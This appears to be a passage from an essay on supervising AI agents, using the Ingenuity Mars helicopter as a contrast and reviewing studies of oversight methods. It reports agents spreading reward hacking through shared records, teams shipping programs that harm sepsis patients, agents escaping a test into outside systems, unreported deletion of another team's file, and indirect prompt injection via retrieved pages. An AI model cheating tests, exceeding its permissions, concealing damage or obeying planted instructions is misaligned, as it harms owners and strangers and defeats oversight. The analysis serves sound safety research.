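The rate at which single agents break rules may not hold for a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. Among agents running on one OpenAI model, 7% of those working alone broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of graded work, 33% broke it in the first round, while the record was still empty.

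Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated when theirs left it out. A person approving the instructions would probably have thought the sentence harmless.

Once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share that cheated after three rounds from 30%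 to 12%.

These findings matter for reviewing agents' work as well as for whether agents obey. When Ingenuity's team rejected a way of flying, nothing else on Mars could copy it. An organization running many agents may have to delete a bad result from shared files as well as reject it, because other agents could copy it. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

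A team can also go wrong while each member keeps to its part of the plan. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had either one agent or a team of nine build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was required to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below a target. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

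The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A supervisor cannot forecast how a team will behave from tests of one agent or of the same team on another task.

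Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they noticed. Together, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the results of the news task less well. The study covered only Anthropic's models.

### Planted instructions

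The other half of the premise is that nobody is trying to redirect the machine. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, describes an attack that embeds instructions in content an agent retrieves, such as a document or web page. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% against such attacks in October. The model scored 99.99% against direct attacks.

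If 97.13% is the share of attempts that fail, an agent that faces 24 independent attempts has about an even chance of following at least one (1 − 0.9713^24 ≈ 0.50). Most websites contain no such attempts, and OpenAI has since released a newer version of the model. But unlike the wind on Mars, someone who plants instructions can keep trying.

The coding agent largely avoids this danger because it has no internet connection and reads mostly the shop's own files. A good model will also follow the rules in nearly all such tasks, and the programmer can look for the exceptions. The packaging agent is more exposed because it mostly reads text from strangers who want the shop's money.

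The problem may fade as models improve. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. But 84 cases are too few to rule out that it breaks the rule up to about 3.5% of the time. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model behaves better seems to depend on the setting.

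Surapani and colleagues suggest a remedy that depends less on the model. Before each tool call, software should check who gave the agent its authority and where the text that prompted the action came from. The agent could then use a supplier's web page to choose a box, but not as authority to make a payment.

### Who bears the worst loss

NASA owned Ingenuity, had agreed to risk it, and could carry on the rover's work without it. Few activities satisfy the premise so completely.

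In the coding task, the worst outcome should be a wasted afternoon, provided the copy really is separate. Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) report that agents also took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during British government tests. An agent that edits postage code without internet access is much less likely to cause this kind of harm.

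There is some rough evidence about how serious incidents are with agents in general use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about agents, classified by an AI model. Of 3,607 incidents, about 41% did no real damage, 38% caused a recoverable loss, 17% were costly to put right, and 3.4% (121 incidents) caused irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are presumably more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance. The collection also can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen, because it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

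Some of the loss may fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and the shop can only accept risks to its own money. In an example Faisal gives from Gray Swan's tests, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The packaging agent could likewise mislead a supplier or pass on a customer's details.

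Spending caps and permissions limit many losses, but they work less well against a false statement in an email or a promise that the shop cannot keep. Insurance could in principle cover the remaining losses, so that strangers would at least receive compensation. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, say that methods for pricing agents' failures and deciding who is responsible for them are still at an early stage.

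### Time and staff

Ingenuity's team had about eight days of mission for every minute of flight. The helicopter stayed on the ground until they were ready.

A programmer can read a coding agent's afternoon of changes to three files in perhaps an hour, so the premise holds for one such agent. Ten agents would produce ten times as much to review. The packaging agent is harder to review even by itself, because its log may cover hundreds of web pages and much of the evidence about whether it chose well is not in the log, such as the quality of boxes that have not yet arrived.

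Bengio and colleagues find that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, both name approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking people to confirm actions. Anthropic also writes in its documentation for Mythos Preview that greater independence makes an agent harder to oversee casually and gives users reasons to oversee it less. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit tired reviewers.

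A shop could avoid starting more work than its people can check by setting the harness to wait for a review after every stretch. The premise would then be true by design, as it was for the helicopter. But waiting gives up much of what the shop is paying for. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the cost of real oversight can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work without people. The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for output, and each reviewer's load doubled. For the premise to hold, a shop would need to set its pace by what reviewers can manage and keep to it even when a competitor goes faster.

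### A delay that someone chose

No one could intervene during Ingenuity's flights because signals took too long to travel between Earth and Mars, and no engineer could have shortened that delay. An AI agent's speed can usually be adjusted, since the same harness can make a payment immediately, hold it for a minute so that someone can object, or hold it until the next working day. When people say that an agent acts too fast to supervise, it is often because they, or the company that sold it, chose to let it act that fast.

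For agents, therefore, the premise usually has to rest on cost. Suppose a person's time costs $50 an hour, a serious mistake occurs in 5% of jobs, and watching would prevent half of these mistakes. In the coding task, a mistake wastes perhaps $100, so four hours of watching costs $200 and saves an average of $2.50, which makes reviewing the result clearly better.

If the packaging agent's mistake would cost $20,000, watching saves $500 on average. Watching constantly for three eight-hour days would cost $1,200, which is more than it saves. But suppose nearly all the danger lies in ten steps, such as accepting terms and paying the deposit. Checking each of those steps for five minutes would cost about $42 in total and save nearly $500. So even if the premise is true of the job as a whole, it can be false of the riskiest steps.

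Every minute of waiting helps an intruder who is inside the shop's computers, and stopping an agent suddenly can leave work half done. These are good reasons to let an agent take particular actions without asking, but not every action. The shop could authorise its security agent to lock accounts immediately and still make it wait for approval before deleting any.

### Four responses compared

Where some of the premises fail, people can narrow the job until they hold, or add forms of control that JPL did not have. Suppose that the packaging agent makes 120 tool calls an hour for 24 working hours, 2,880 in all, and that on the first morning it tries to place a badly mistaken order. Four kinds of supervision would treat the order differently:

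| Supervision | People's time over three days | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| A one-hour review every evening | 3 hours | Someone finds it that evening, perhaps after the goods have left |
| A person watching, able to interrupt | 24 hours | The person may cancel it within minutes, if they notice |
| A five-minute pause for approval at ten important steps | 50 minutes | It waits until someone has read it |
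| An AI supervisor that refers 1% of calls to a person, at two minutes each | About an hour | The supervisor blocks it at once, if it recognises the mistake |

The times are assumptions, but their order of magnitude explains why few companies will choose to watch everything. The methods also fail in different ways, so a company may want to use more than one.

### Approving bounded stretches

Ingenuity's pattern best suits work that people can inspect as a whole and throw away. A reviewer who reads a finished change can see how its parts fit together, which is hard while answering one prompt after another. The reviewer can also choose to do this when alert. Safin and Balta describe another suitable job, in which an agent scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page. It can work almost alone because it cannot change any official record.

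Both jobs satisfy the premise about loss so well that failing the other premises matters less. If the legislation agent meets an unexpected document or summarises it badly, the reader can open the original. The pattern offers little when a single action can do serious, lasting harm, because a later review can detect the harm but not prevent it.

### Keeping a live power to interrupt

After approving the work, a person can learn something that nobody knew at the time. A supplier might go bankrupt on the second day, or a customer might call to complain. No approval or fallback response written beforehand covers every such event, but people who can interrupt the work can act on the news while it still matters.

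Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such a power for "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, and override or reverse its output. They must also have a stop button or something similar that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

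These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay, and Gardhouse and colleagues give the new start dates as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but the shop's packaging agent probably would not count as high-risk. Only some agents will, for example because a court or school uses them for certain decisions.

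Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 fits agents poorly because it assumes that people can follow what an agent is doing in real time, and that stopping or reversing it is technically possible. An automatic kill switch needs triggers specified in advance, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to. The Act also puts most of the burden on the company that builds the system. The organisation using it must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it when risks arise, but is not clearly required to carry out all of the builder's oversight measures.

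A system built exactly like Ingenuity would have trouble meeting the Act's wording. Ingenuity could stop itself with an emergency landing, but no person could order one during a flight. The Act qualifies its requirements with "as appropriate and proportionate", which might exempt a machine on another planet. That phrase seems unlikely to exempt an agent in a data centre merely because its owner set it to run fast.

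The criticisms show that a stop button is insufficient, but they don't show that it is useless. Bengio and colleagues recommend building the controls outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. They also describe a graduated response that IBM calls a "containment ladder". The software first slows the agent's tool calls, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down only in critical cases. For the packaging agent, the first steps could block payments while still letting it read. An interruption would then disrupt less work, and people might be more willing to use it on a suspicion.

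### Slowing down at consequential steps

Pausing at important steps uses the main difference from Mars. The packaging agent can read hundreds of pages at full speed and wait only when it is about to commit the shop to something. Ten pauses of five minutes add less than an hour to three days of work. Even if each approval took two hours, the agent could often work on other parts of the job while it waited.

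Having the agent ask for approval before it places an order also makes several of the premises true. By then the agent has found a supplier and received a quote, so the reviewer judges a particular order in known conditions instead of a plan to find a supplier. The reviewer can also see whether the agent has followed its instructions so far, and the loss has not happened yet.

Someone still has to decide which steps are consequential. Singapore's guidance for agents, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. The first two are fairly easy to recognise in a payment or a deletion, but harder to recognise in a friendly email that a court might later treat as a contract, or in a series of small orders that together empty the account. If the shop keeps adding steps to the list to catch such cases, its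 staff will be back to approving prompts all day.

### AI supervisors

Only software can examine all 2,880 calls as they happen, and only an AI model, which does not tire, can judge many of the calls that no simple rule covers. There is good evidence, at least in tests, that models can recognise bad work. Vaid's AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and Anthropic's auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

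Agents can recognise a problem and still fail to prevent it, as those that copied rejected cheats did. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several arrangements in which agents reviewed one another's work, including reviews focused on safety, but none reliably closed the gap between teams and single agents. They had more success when they put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and let it change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the team's manager. An AI supervisor may therefore need the authority to fix problems as well as comment on them, and people would then have to supervise that agent too.

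Adding a second supervisor may also help less than expected, because both supervisors can miss the same commands. In Anthropic's test, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands and the human testers missed 86.4%. If their mistakes had been independent, the two together would have blocked 90.5% (1 − 0.11 × 0.864). They actually blocked 89.6%, so the testers mostly caught commands that auto mode had already caught. The mistakes of two copies of the same model could overlap even more.

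Bengio and colleagues warn that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. Ingenuity also had supervisors that worked at machine speed, such as the watchdog timer and the chip that could hand control to the spare flight computer. They were much simpler than the software they monitored, and engineers could specify in advance exactly when each should act. A supervising model is roughly as complicated as the agent it monitors, so people cannot approve its decisions in advance in the same way. They have to sample its work, test it with known faults and review its record, much as they would for the agent.
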